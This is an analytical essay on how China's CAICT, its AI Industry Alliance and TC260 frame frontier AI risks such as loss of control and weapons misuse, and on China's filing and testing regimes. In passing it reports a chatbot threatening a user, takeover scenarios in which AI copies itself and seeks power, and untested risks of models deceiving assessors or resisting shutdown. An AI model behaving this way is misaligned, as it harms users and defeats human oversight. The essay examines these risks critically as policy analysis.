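# Frontier Risk in the Reports and Safety Commitments of China's CAICT and AI Industry Alliance

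## Who writes these texts, and what authority do they carry?

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院) is a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It runs the secretariat of the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA, 中国人工智能产业发展联盟), whose members include several hundred companies, universities and state bodies. Both publish on the governance of large AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments that the alliance released.

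None of these documents is law, but they are worth reading closely because CAICT's staff help ministries draft policy, test commercial AI products and work with the companies that build China's most capable models. It is an open question how these quasi-official authors treat the gravest risks of advanced AI: that a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, or that people lose the ability to stop it. The answer depends partly on who wrote each document and what it can oblige anyone to do.

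### The institute and its alliance

CAICT dates from 1957, according to Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese-language media, and became known for its work in telecommunications. *Profile* (2018), by the Washington think tank New America, gives its former name as the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research and says it does regulatory work as well as research. CAICT experts contributed to China's Cybersecurity Law and sit on working groups of TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. CAICT is also certified to take part in the state's security reviews of network products. New America interprets CAICT's white papers, including those on AI safety, as an attempt by MIIT to secure a role in fields where several party and state bodies compete.

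In its 2021 brochure *产品服务导册* ("Guide to products and services"), CAICT claims to have led the support work for drafting 17 state-level documents and 112 ministerial ones since 2013. This is advertising, and "support" could mean anything from background research to writing the text. On a single page of the brochure, CAICT also offers customers evaluations of "trustworthy AI", help with AI standards, and research on AI policy. It therefore sells tests in a field where it also advises on the rules and helps to write the standards.

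The alliance launched at a ceremony on 13 October 2017. Cheng (2017), in the *China Daily* article *China calls for AI alliance*, reported that more than 240 companies and institutes had joined and that several ministries backed it. CAICT says it founded the alliance, but Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), credit a group of institutions under the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Science and Technology, MIIT and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. Both accounts could be true if the ministries sponsored the alliance and CAICT organised it.

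Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA, according to the CAICT release that accompanied CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), the revised version of the companies' promises. CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of Chinese institutions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) presents it as China's answer to other countries' AI safety institutes. Company staff also hold alliance posts. Bao Chenfu, who chairs Baidu's security technology committee, is deputy head of the expert committee of AIIA's safety governance committee, according to *专家会员* ("Expert members"), another industry body's directory.

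Luong and Arnold counted 567 named members on the alliance's March 2020 list, of which 511 were companies, 31 academic institutions and 21 government entities. But state-owned enterprises and government members made up nearly half of the vice-chairs, compared with 19 percent of ordinary board members and 9 percent of the lowest tier. Luong and Arnold think it reasonable to assume that the alliance's activities follow the central government's priorities, even where industry would prefer something else. New America's *Translation* (2019) of an early alliance text uses the label "pseudo-official", which seems about right.

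Most of these members joined for reasons other than safety. The alliance runs competitions whose finalists can receive subsidies, tax benefits and office space. iDeepWise, a company that specialises in brain-inspired AI and deep learning, won the alliance's medical AI competition in 2018 and received a 500,000 yuan prize, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and a 20 million yuan investment from a state-backed fund. Most members also did not build anything like a frontier system. Luong and Arnold counted 158 companies that did only AI, and just 2 percent of those concentrated on general-purpose tools. The companies able to train very large models were diversified giants such as Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. The count is old and predates DeepSeek.

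### What each kind of document can oblige anyone to do

CAICT's reports go by several names, which don't indicate different levels of authority. According to a notice at the front of CAICT's *人工智能发展报告(2024 年)* (2024) ("AI Development Report"), one series of white papers will now be called blue books, with the same editorial approach and quality standard. The cover of CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) ("Research Report on AI Safety Governance") uses both "blue book" and "research report". None of these titles makes a report binding. The one obligation in the front matter of the 2024 report is that people who quote the report must credit CAICT.

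An alliance standard goes a step further because it is a specification that products can be tested against. Companies adopt it voluntarily. Customers may ask for the test certificate, but that is market pressure, not state pressure. Alliance standards are also separate from the standards of the ministry, MIIT, which held the first meeting of an AI standardization technical committee on 27 December 2024. Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee* describes the committee as the ministry's first of its kind.

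Pledges bind only the organisations that sign them, and only by their word. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) are pledges of this kind, made by seventeen companies. AGORA, an online collection of AI governance documents, describes them as industry self-regulation.

Regulations, by contrast, are binding on the providers of the services they cover. China has three main ones on AI, listed in *A brief review of China's AI industry and regulations*: the Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services (2021), the Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services (2022), and the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023). Some providers must also register their products with the authorities. The *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the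 Digital Age* (2023), a CAICT text that CSET translated, counts 15 registered vendors among at least 56 that had deployed large models in government.

TC260's frameworks carry more authority than the pledges but less than the regulations. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (September 2024) sets out principles, risks and recommended measures, mostly in sentences with "should", and sets no penalties. It still has more official weight than anything from AIIA because it comes from the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, divides Chinese AI governance into layers of national guidance, regulations, science ethics, voluntary standards and local action, with no separate layer for CAICT's research reports.

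| Document | Issuer | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Research report, white paper, blue book | CAICT or an AIIA working group | Nobody |
| Alliance standard | AIIA | Organisations that choose to adopt it |
| Pledge or commitments | AIIA, together with the signatories | Signatories, on their word |
| Governance framework | TC260 | Nobody directly; it guides developers, providers and users |
| Regulation | Cyberspace Administration and other state bodies | Providers of the services it covers |

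### Four terms

**Large model** (大模型) is the usual Chinese term for large language models and other big general-purpose systems. CAICT's 2024 development report ties the term to the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most chatbots, and lists three traits of such models. They improve as developers add parameters, data and computing power. One model can handle many tasks, such as conversation and image generation. Developers can also adapt a model later, for example by training it further on specialist data or connecting it to outside documents. The report's description sets no minimum size, and its examples range from MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. A report on "large models" therefore covers many more systems than the few most capable ones of the day, and advice that suits the whole class may miss what is specific to those few.

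*Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers in the field tend to use "safety" for harm that an AI system causes and "security" for protection against attacks on it. In the bilingual framework of July 2025, the translators translated *anquan* as "security and safety" for company teams and model testing, "security" for infrastructure, and "safety" in a line on evaluating large models. The English title of a Chinese document is therefore a poor guide to its contents. A company that promises *anquan* may be promising to prevent harm from its models, to protect its data, or both.

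**Frontier risk** here means severe, large-scale harm that the most capable general models could cause, either because someone misuses them for weapons or major cyberattacks or because people lose control of them. A Chinese text can address these risks without using the phrase, as version 1.0 of TC260's framework does. It warns that AI could make it far easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that AI might one day try to seize control from humans.

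**Loss of control** (失控) is the hardest of the four to define. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), acknowledges that the Chinese literature had no established definition of the term for AI. Its author, the legal scholar Li Qiang, starts from the ordinary meaning of control and defines an AI system as out of control if it fails to operate according to the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise its operation and intervene in it.

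The first half is broad enough to include a translation program that garbles a contract, which fails to meet its intended goal but is not a catastrophe. The second half is much closer to what researchers on severe risk worry about, and "loss of control" here has that narrower sense, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system.

Chinese official texts also use 失控 ("loss of control") for other things. The glossary quotes a passage from version 2.0 of TC260's framework, released in September 2025, under the heading of loss of control over *knowledge* of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The danger there is that terrorists could learn from a model what states have tried to keep from them, even if the model obeys its instructions. In version 1.0, "loss of control" also appears in a passage on self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, alongside degraded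 performance and interruptions of service. A search for 失控 will therefore return passages about rogue AI, leaked weapons knowledge and faulty machinery, and readers can distinguish these meanings only from context.

### Do the alliance's texts foreshadow regulation?

AIIA's voluntary promises about frontier risk carry more weight if its pledges tend to become law. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, believes they do. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), he writes that AIIA working groups under CAICT officials made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 and created a Joint Pledge on self-discipline. By his account, these recommendations formed the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. He suggests that the December 2024 commitments could also foreshadow policy, given MIIT's backing.

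AIIA published a draft of the Joint Pledge on 31 May 2019 and took comments until the end of June. Its eighteen articles commit signatories to human dignity, fairness, privacy, explainable systems, ethical review and public education. Article 5 comes closest to frontier risk. It commits signatories to keep AI systems controllable throughout their life cycle, evaluate potential risks, and ensure that humans can supervise a system and promptly take it over, to avoid harm from a loss of control. This is striking in an industry text written more than three years before ChatGPT, but the article sets no test and no level of risk at which anyone must act. The final articles require signatories to obey existing law, encourage them to accept society's supervision, and let AIIA revise and interpret the pledge.

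The later rules cover subjects that no article of the draft pledge addresses. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the 2021 rules require companies to intervene in what their systems recommend, give users new rights over the recommendations they receive, and protect gig workers when an algorithm schedules their work. The 2022 rules cover synthetic media such as deepfakes. Any overlap between the pledge and the rules is in their general principles.

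Matt Sheehan, Singer's colleague at the Carnegie Endowment, instead traces both sets of rules to the Communist Party's long-standing concern about what people create and spread online, which he calls the "initial spark" in a 2024 paper. In an earlier paper in the same series (2023), he treats information control as a central goal of all three AI regulations. The pledge contains nothing about information control.

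Sheehan's history is consistent with the idea that the alliance could have influenced policy. He describes a policy process that includes mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at platform companies. AIIA's working groups are the sort of place where such people meet, and CAICT can pass their ideas to the ministries through its drafting work. Singer may well be right that some of those ideas reached policymakers this way. But although the order of events is clear, his article states the link in a few lines and provides no drafting history or shared wording to support it, so the influence remains an inference.

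A rival explanation is that both the pledge and the rules grew out of priorities the state already had. The national AI plan of 2017 called for attention to policy and ethics two years before the pledge. New America's translators noted at the time that phrases such as "secure/safe and controllable" fitted the wider vocabulary of Chinese digital policy. If Luong and Arnold are right about who steers the alliance, its texts would probably resemble later regulation even if no regulator had read them.

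The commitments of December 2024 allow a second check, this time on frontier risk. If the alliance leads and officials follow, something from the commitments should reappear in version 2.0 of TC260's framework. But on the risks in the relevant passages, which the glossary quotes, the standards committee was ahead of the alliance. One passage describes an AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with humanity for control. Nearly the same list appeared in version 1.0, three months before the companies signed the commitments. The warning about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons was also in version 1.0.

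None of the wording that the glossary quotes from version 2.0 points to the alliance as its source. One line seems to give Singer's view more support. It describes developers testing their models regularly to judge whether they might bring a risk of loss of control, and the seventeen companies had also promised to test their models. (The glossary's English version has developers "required" to do this, but the Chinese has no word for a requirement.) Testing is a common idea, though. Version 1.0 already called for a testing and assessment system based on levels of risk, and Singer himself thinks that the Chinese commitments drew directly on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

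An AIIA pledge is weak evidence of what Chinese law will require next, but better evidence of what a ministry's institute and the country's largest AI companies are willing to agree on publicly.

### Four questions for every text

Four narrow questions are more useful for comparing these documents than a general impression of how "serious" they are, because so many of them contain the word *anquan* and so few bind anyone. The questions were written for this comparison, and neither CAICT nor AIIA has adopted them.

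1. Do the authors name a frontier risk, such as help with mass-casualty weapons or loss of control in the narrow sense?
2. Do they give it a category of its own, or does it appear as an example under some other heading?
3. Do they explain how to measure it, with a test, an indicator or a threshold?
4. Do they tie an action to the result, so that a bad score obliges someone to do something, for example to hold back a model?

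A text can do well on the first question and fail the rest. It is easy to mention a risk, but a company that ties a release decision to a test result might have to give up a product.

The questions also apply to texts from outside the alliance, such as version 1.0 of TC260's framework. It names both kinds of frontier risk but gives neither its own category. The misuse of weapons knowledge comes under "real-world risks", as one item on dual-use technology, and loss of control is the last of three "ethical risks", after discrimination and the disruption of the traditional social order. Under the framework, all developers should keep sensitive data on weapons out of training sets and improve their ability to trace what people finally use a system for. These measures apply from the start, whatever a test might show. Only registration and safety protection across a system's whole life cycle depend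 on a threshold. The framework calls for both when a system's computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold", but it gives no figure, so developers cannot tell whether their models have reached it.

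## How did the 2023 blue report classify the risks of large models?

In November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences published *大模型治理蓝皮报告（2023 年）* (2023) ("Blue Report on Large Model Governance: From Rules to Practice"), which describes what could go wrong with large models and what China should do about it. CAICT's Policy and Economy Institute wrote it with an algorithm-security laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body. The Policy and Economy Institute also wrote the report on large models in government that CSET translated. Jeffrey Ding, who publishes translations of Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, unofficially translated the last two chapters into English as *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)* (2023).

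About six of the report's 67 pages deal with the risks. The rest cover other matters, such as training data, copyright and foreign AI policy. CAICT doesn't seem to have built its later work on the report. In the preface to its January 2026 report, CAICT names four earlier publications that it builds on, and the 2023 report is not among them.

### Twelve risks under four headings

| Heading | Risk | Example in the report |
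|---|---|---|
| Defects of the technology | Hallucination, which makes output untrustworthy | OpenAI executive Mira Murati on ChatGPT's invented facts |
| | Emergent abilities, which make a model's capabilities uncontrollable | A chatbot's threats against a user |
| | Vulnerability to attack | Odd suffixes on a prompt that get past a model's filters |
| Individuals | Narrower information and biased output | Religious and gender bias in GPT-3 |
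| | Misuse that harms personal dignity, and over-reliance on AI | ChatGPT's false claim that a law professor had harassed students |
| | Emotional AI that disturbs human relationships | "AI companions" |
| Companies | Leaks of personal data and trade secrets | OpenAI's broad rights over what users type into ChatGPT |
| | Copyright infringement | Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI |
| | Data security failures | Samsung staff who entered company data into ChatGPT |
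| Society | Job losses and the unrest that could follow | A Goldman Sachs estimate of the effect on office and legal work |
| | A wider digital divide | The $63 million cost of training GPT-4 |
| | Deepfakes and attacks that endanger public safety | A doctored stop sign that a self-driving system takes for a speed limit |

One of the report's four headings covers a cause of harm, defects in the technology, while the other three group harms by who suffers them. Some problems therefore appear twice. For example, the report lists tricking a model with specially crafted input as both a technical defect and a danger to society.

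Neither principle concerns severity. The blue report doesn't rank the twelve risks, estimate their likelihood or discuss how many people each could hurt. A later chapter has a table of the four risk levels in the European Union's draft AI Act, from "unacceptable" to "minimal", with the duties that attach to each, but the report doesn't sort its own list that way.

The twelve risks in the 2023 blue report do not include help with weapons of mass destruction. The report does cover help with cyberattacks, describing attackers who used ChatGPT to write code that exploited a target's weaknesses more efficiently. But it lists this under vulnerability to attack, alongside tricks for getting past a model's filters. These are quite different problems, since an attacker who has a model write attack code is using it against another target, and a developer could fix one problem without fixing the other.

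A second CAICT institute selected similar risks the following month in a report with the AI company SenseTime. The preface to that report, *大模型可信赖研究报告（2023 年）* (2023) ("Research Report on Trustworthy Large Models"), lists security flaws, privacy leaks, attacks, discrimination, and infringement and misuse as its examples of risk.

### The passage on catastrophe

The taxonomy's only catastrophic scenario comes at the end of the paragraph on emergence. According to the report, large models sometimes perform very well on tasks they weren't specifically trained for, including ones that need complex reasoning, while smaller models usually lack these abilities. Researchers can see that the abilities appear once a model passes a certain size, but they can't determine what that size is. The report concludes that emergent abilities are sudden, unpredictable and uncontrollable.

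The blue report then gives the example of a user who deliberately provoked ChatGPT, which threatened to reveal the user's IP address and home and to damage the user's reputation. It adds that quite a few AI researchers have warned that a sufficiently powerful model, if poorly controlled, could surpass human intelligence and become "the dominant force on Earth", with "catastrophic consequences" (灾难性后果). The paragraph ends with this warning, and the next one discusses hackers.

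The 2023 blue report attributes the warning to unnamed researchers and neither endorses nor disputes it. The report has 49 footnotes, but none for the warning or the story about the chatbot.

The story is also poor support for the warning. A chatbot that produces threatening text has not shown that it could carry out the threat, and it's far from clear that writing threats is an emergent ability. A model could also acquire unexpected skills and still do as it's told. To get from unexpected skills to a model that dominates the planet, the report would need to give some reason to think the model would pursue its own goals and explain why people couldn't stop it. It does neither, and it treats the difficulty of predicting a model's abilities as if it were the difficulty of controlling its behavior.

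Emergence is still a reasonable first concern. If dangerous abilities can appear suddenly at an unknown model size, tests on today's model reveal little about a larger successor, so developers have good reason to repeat the tests as they scale up. On this point, the blue report's recommendations include only a general call for better early warning of large-model risks.

Related ideas appear elsewhere in the report, mostly in descriptions of what others are doing. The report summarises the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries agreed at a summit in Britain that month, including its concern that general-purpose models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. It mentions a United Nations proposal to ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. It also notes that the US government had widened its focus from bias and privacy to chemical, biological, radiological,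 nuclear and cyber threats. This is the report's only mention of AI and weapons of mass destruction, and the report doesn't discuss whether China should widen its focus in the same way.

In its preface and again in its chapter on governance, the blue report gives three reasons of its own why regulators can no longer settle everything before a product launches: AI changes quickly, its inner workings are opaque, and its "autonomous evolution" (自主演化) is hard to control. The report doesn't explain what it means by autonomous evolution. The term could refer to systems that improve themselves or to models whose behaviour shifts after release.

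### Loss of control as a problem of values

The chapter on ethics opens with the claim that escaping human control is a "typical ethical risk" of large models, this time without attributing it to anyone else. This was not CAICT's standard wording. The preface to CAICT's *人工智能伦理治理研究报告(2023 年)* (2023) ("Research Report on AI Ethics Governance"), published a month later, lists the ethical challenges of generative AI as bias, invasion of privacy, unclear responsibility and false content.

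But the claim is much milder than it sounds. The report attributes the risk of losing control (失控) largely to emergence, which could lead models to go beyond human control and generate ethically risky content that doesn't conform to human values. The harm it describes is objectionable output, which is well short of loss of control in the narrow sense. By this description, a chatbot that made a racist remark would count as out of control even if its operator could switch it off at any moment.

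Their remedy is value alignment (价值对齐), which they define as making an AI system's abilities and behaviour consistent with people's values, real intentions, interests and ethical principles. They describe work at three stages:

- **Data.** Developers remove ethical and safety problems from the training data.
- **Training.** Developers use human feedback to teach the model people's preferences, and study its inner workings so that they can explain its answers.
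- **Use.** Testers attack the model to find hidden problems, and filters block risky output.

The blue report discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that OpenAI used for ChatGPT and GPT-4, at greatest length. According to the report, developers first train a base model to predict the correct output for a given input. Human trainers then rank the model's different answers by quality. Developers use these rankings to adjust the model and repeat the cycle. The report credits the method with better answers, less bias and greater safety.

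They also acknowledge three weaknesses. Collecting human feedback for more complex models takes a lot of resources. Trainers bring their own values, so somebody has to find a way to reach consensus. Keeping a system in line with human values over the long term is still an unsolved problem.

The report omits the weakness of RLHF that matters most for frontier risk, which is that it works only if trainers can recognise a bad answer. If a model surpassed human intelligence, as in the passage on emergence, its trainers might unknowingly approve wrong or harmful answers. Paying for more feedback wouldn't help. The report's one-sentence remark about the long term comes closest to this worry.

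The blue report's examples suggest a concern with more ordinary problems. A box in the discussion describes a medical algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used past spending as a measure of future need. The report later mentions OpenAI's plan to put 20 percent of its computing power into a four-year alignment project, followed immediately by the broadcaster Phoenix TV's datasets for aligning AI with Chinese culture. It even cites the European Parliament's ban on real-time remote biometric identification as a sign that governments accept value alignment, a use of the term broad enough to cover almost any rule about AI.

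### Filing before launch

The authors introduce three tools (filing, assessment and tracing) as ways to address the risks of "uncontrollability" and misuse.

Filing (备案) requires a company to describe its algorithm to the regulator and obtain a number for it. According to Zou and Zhang's *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, this duty comes from the Interim Measures on generative AI, which several ministries issued in July 2023. Article 17 of the Measures covers services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", roughly those that could sway or rally many people.

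CAICT and the Chinese Academy of Sciences describe how a company files an algorithm with the regulator. The company enters details about itself, its algorithm and its product in an online system. For the algorithm, it gives the name and field of use and describes the data, the model, the risks and its measures against them. It also attaches its own safety assessment and a text for publication. Baidu, for example, would file its Wenxin algorithm and link it to the ERNIE Bot app and website. If the filing passes review, the regulator issues a number that the company must display to users.

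By November 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had issued 151 filing numbers for "deep synthesis" algorithms, the legal term for algorithms that generate or alter text, images, sound and video. Of these, 100 were for generative AI, with 64 going to companies that offered a service to users and 36 to companies that supplied the underlying technology. Beijing, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shanghai accounted for 87 percent of the 100.

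The current figures come from a different register, which lists generative AI services instead of algorithms, so they don't continue the old series. The register contained 1,245 services as of 31 October 2026, according to CAC's notice on newly filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had also registered 955 applications that run on a model already on file. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that neither figure is a count of models or companies. Beijing had more than 200 models on file in January 2026, or 30 percent of the national total, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

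Filing has recently sped up. The total number of filed services was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 868 at the end of April 2026, according to Mondaq's legal guide *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?"). The rate rose from 30 new services a month over those four months to about 63 a month from May to October. In April the regulator launched a campaign against AI abuses, and failure to file was one of its first targets. The campaign probably pushed some companies to file, although market growth may explain part of the rise.

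Officials learn from a filing who runs a service, what data went into it and which risks the company admits to. This is useful against privacy violations, dubious training data and harmful content, because officials know whom to contact when something goes wrong. It's much less useful against emergent abilities, since a company can't describe an ability it hasn't discovered.

The filing trigger is a bigger problem for frontier risk, because a company's duty to file depends on its audience and not on what its model can do. According to Mondaq, the Interim Measures don't apply to research, or to uses that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. A company must therefore file for a modest chatbot with a large following, but it could train a far more capable model and run it internally without filing under these rules. If loss of control is a real danger, it could arise in that setting.

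### Assessment before and after launch

Article 17 also requires a safety assessment of the same services. The blue report interprets this as a duty both before launch and during operation, and traces it to 2017 rules on online news and 2018 rules on internet services. It describes concern about the security of information content as the assessment's "core starting point".

According to the blue report, assessments of large models in late 2023 mostly measured ability. The usual test sets covered Chinese comprehension, knowledge and reasoning, with multiple-choice and true-or-false questions taken from exams. A few organisations, including Tsinghua University, Ant Group and CAICT itself, had begun to test safety. China had a national standard for assessing the security of machine-learning algorithms but none specifically for large models, and AIIA was drafting its own method.

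The 2023 blue report criticizes this system more sharply than anything else it covers. According to the report, assessors lacked efficient tools and shared indicators, institutions worked separately and produced too many standards, and developers gamed the rankings (刷分). One unnamed model came tenth on SuperCLUE, a Chinese leaderboard, but near the top in an assessment by the consulting firm IDC.

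These problems would matter even more when testing for severe risks. Exam questions can reveal bias, factual errors and, if the exam covers it, dangerous knowledge. They reveal very little about how a model behaves when it has tools and a long task to complete. The report doesn't mention any test for weapons knowledge, for deceiving an assessor or for resisting shutdown. If developers inflate scores on harmless exams, they would have a stronger motive to cheat on a safety test that could block a launch.

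### Tracing generated content

Tracing is meant to show whether an existing text, image or recording came from a person or a model, and if from a model, which one.

One method is an invisible watermark. The provider alters the content slightly, so that software can detect the change but people can't. Alibaba puts such marks in the images that its text-to-image service generates. In other products, such as its chatbot Tongyi Qianwen, it uses marks that survive a screenshot. The other method uses a detector, which looks for statistical patterns typical of machine output and needs no cooperation from the provider. LLMDet, one of the detectors that the authors praise, comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences institute that houses their laboratory.

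Watermarking and detection both had serious gaps. Text was technically difficult to watermark, and companies had no common format for their marks. According to the report, a mark could lead investigators to the user of the content but not to its provider. Detectors also performed poorly on text, and OpenAI's caught only 26 percent of AI-written passages. Intel's detector of fake videos was 96 percent accurate by the company's own figure.

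Tracing is well suited to deepfakes, fraud and defamation, where people need to know that a recording is false. China has since extended this approach with measures on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's AI bulletin that month. But a label doesn't make weapons instructions less useful to someone who follows them, and someone who asks a model for attack code has no reason to publish it. A watermark also wouldn't stop a system that had escaped its operators' control.

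None of the three tools addresses unemployment or the digital divide, which are also among the twelve risks. The blue report proposes technology aid for developing countries to narrow the divide, but it proposes nothing for people who lose their jobs.

### The four questions

The blue report names frontier risks. It mentions loss of control twice, once as a warning from other people and once as its own claim, though the harm it attaches to its own claim is bad content. It gives an example of help with cyberattacks. It mentions help with mass-casualty weapons only in its summary of American policy.

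The report gives none of these risks its own category. The closest of its twelve entries is the one on emergence, which covers everything from unexpected reasoning skill to the end of human dominance.

The blue report also proposes no way to measure the danger. The only threshold in its discussion of it is the model size at which new abilities emerge, and the authors stress that nobody knows what that size is. They do recommend a national platform to test models for resistance to attack, hidden backdoors and explainability, but a model could pass all of those tests and still be able to help someone build a weapon.

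The report covers the link between test results and action more fully for general risks than for frontier risk. Companies whose services fall under Article 17 must file and undergo assessment, so a model's launch depends on these steps. It also recommends that the government grade large models by risk, using experience from trials in fields such as media, education and medicine. Grades based on such trials would probably depend more on where people use a model than on how capable it is. Companies would submit periodic risk assessments and report serious incidents after they happened.

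The blue report deliberately favours correcting problems as they arise. It endorses "agile governance", an idea from the World Economic Forum, under which regulators step in early, adjust their rules often and give companies room for trial and error. This approach makes much more sense for hallucinations and biased answers, which a developer can fix in the next version, than for a disaster that nobody could undo. The report seems to reflect this distinction, since it would let companies correct problems on their own only where the risk is low, but it sets no stricter procedure for the gravest cases.

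They do call for progress on a national AI law with "red lines", without saying what those should be. China's legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but had published no official draft at the time of Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

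## What did CAICT's 2024 reports add?

In December 2024, when seventeen companies signed the alliance's safety commitments, CAICT published three reports that deal with AI risk. The most detailed is *人工智能风险治理报告（2024 年）* ("AI Risk Governance Report"), in which CAICT's AI institute advises companies on finding, rating and handling the risks of their own systems. The AI Development Report surveys the whole industry and has a chapter on safety. The third is *人工智能治理蓝皮书（2024 年）* ("AI Governance Blue Book").

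According to Concordia AI, all three address frontier risks such as loss of control and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, as does a September 2024 report by CAICT and Alibaba Cloud. However, the 31-page Risk Governance Report discusses CBRN weapons in only two sentences.

The 2023 blue report mostly discussed what regulators could do. The Risk Governance Report focuses on companies, for three reasons. Laws take a long time to write, while developers moved from language models to agents and robots within about two years. Open-source models spread across borders, so governments can easily write rules for them but struggle to enforce those rules. And many firms may contribute to a single product. CAICT cites a 2023 Brookings Institution article about companies that adapt another developer's model and build it into their own software. Neither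 the original developer nor the company adapting the model understands the whole system, which makes errors and loss of control more likely.

These are good reasons to ask more of companies, but they don't justify letting each company decide how much danger other people should put up with, as the report does.

### A new level for humanity as a whole

CAICT divides AI risks into endogenous (内生) risks, which arise inside a system, and derivative (衍生) risks, which arise when people use it.

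| Origin | Area | Risks | CAICT's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the system | Data | Poisoned or badly labelled training data; sensitive information in uncleaned data | X's plan to share user data with outside partners, who may train AI on it |
| | Algorithms and models | Decisions that nobody can explain or take responsibility for; manipulated inputs; theft of a model's parameters | None |
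| | Software and infrastructure | Back doors and other security holes | Flaws in several open-source AI projects, reported in October 2024 |
| Use of the system | Individuals and organisations | Leaks of private data and trade secrets; copyright infringement, crime, false information and ethical problems | A deepfake fraud in Hong Kong that involved HK$200 million |
| | Country and society | Threats to public opinion and political security; upheaval in employment | An IMF estimate that AI will affect 40 percent of jobs in emerging markets |
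| | All of humanity | Energy use and carbon emissions; misuse of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons capabilities | OpenAI's warning about its o1 model |

The 2023 taxonomy had headings for technical defects, individuals, companies and society. The last row of the 2024 taxonomy has no counterpart among them, and it includes the most obvious omission from the earlier list. CAICT writes that people could misuse AI's capabilities in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and threaten the safety of all humanity.

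Other risks no longer appear, including hallucination, the digital divide and AI companions. The entry on emergent abilities is also gone, along with its warning that AI could become the dominant force on Earth. Help with cyberattacks is now covered, at best, by a general reference to crime.

CAICT added the misuse of weapons knowledge and dropped its one scenario of AI taking over. It still uses the term 失控 (loss of control) in a sentence that introduces the two kinds of risk. It classes "loss of control or wrong decisions" while a system is running as endogenous problems that cause "operational" risks. It then warns that derivative problems, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, could do greater harm as AI spreads. By "loss of control", CAICT probably means a malfunctioning machine, since it would be very strange to warn that discrimination could do more harm than an AI that nobody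 could stop.

CAICT's evidence for the weapons risk is a statement by OpenAI. According to CAICT, OpenAI admitted in September 2024 that o1 "significantly" increased the danger of misuse and posed the highest level of risk on CBRN questions. This overstates what OpenAI found. OpenAI rated the model "medium" for CBRN risk, the second of four levels.

The AI Development Report has a similar taxonomy, again with a top level for humanity as a whole. CAICT describes the risks at that level as "unsustainable" and "uncontrollable" (不可持续、不可控). Its example of unsustainability is the training of GPT-3, which used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide. On uncontrollability, it writes that frontier models could in future cause "uncontrollable extreme risks" (不可控的极端风险) in the CBRN field.

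That is the strongest statement about frontier risk in either report. But CAICT is calling the danger from weapons uncontrollable here, not the AI itself. The AI Development Report also covers military use, which the other taxonomy leaves out, and cites the Israeli army's use of AI to strike more than 11,000 targets in Gaza.

A level for harms to all of humanity brings the classification closer to one based on severity, because it separates harms to one person from harms to everyone. The measure is still crude, since it puts carbon emissions from data centres in the same row as a nuclear attack. Both affect the whole world, but they differ greatly in speed, likelihood and what a developer could do about them.

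### Has the understanding of risk changed?

In the preface to the Risk Governance Report, CAICT claims that understanding of AI risk is becoming more global, forward-looking, systematic and interlinked. As evidence, it gives short summaries of other documents.

For the global trend, CAICT cites the Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations and China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls AI governance a common task for all countries. For the systematic trend, it cites a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST that covers an AI system from design to retirement, a German government guide to generative models, and its own 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI.

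The material on forward-looking risk bears most directly on frontier risk:

- The Bletchley Declaration, which the 2023 blue report had already summarised, named misuse of frontier models and accidental loss of control over them as possible causes of catastrophe.
- Britain's AI Safety Institute made the autonomy and the misuse of frontier models its core risk categories.
- About 70 percent of respondents in a United Nations report worried that harm from AI would become much more widespread and severe within 18 months.
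- The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, identified 38 possible future risks and selected ten that deserved more attention from policymakers.

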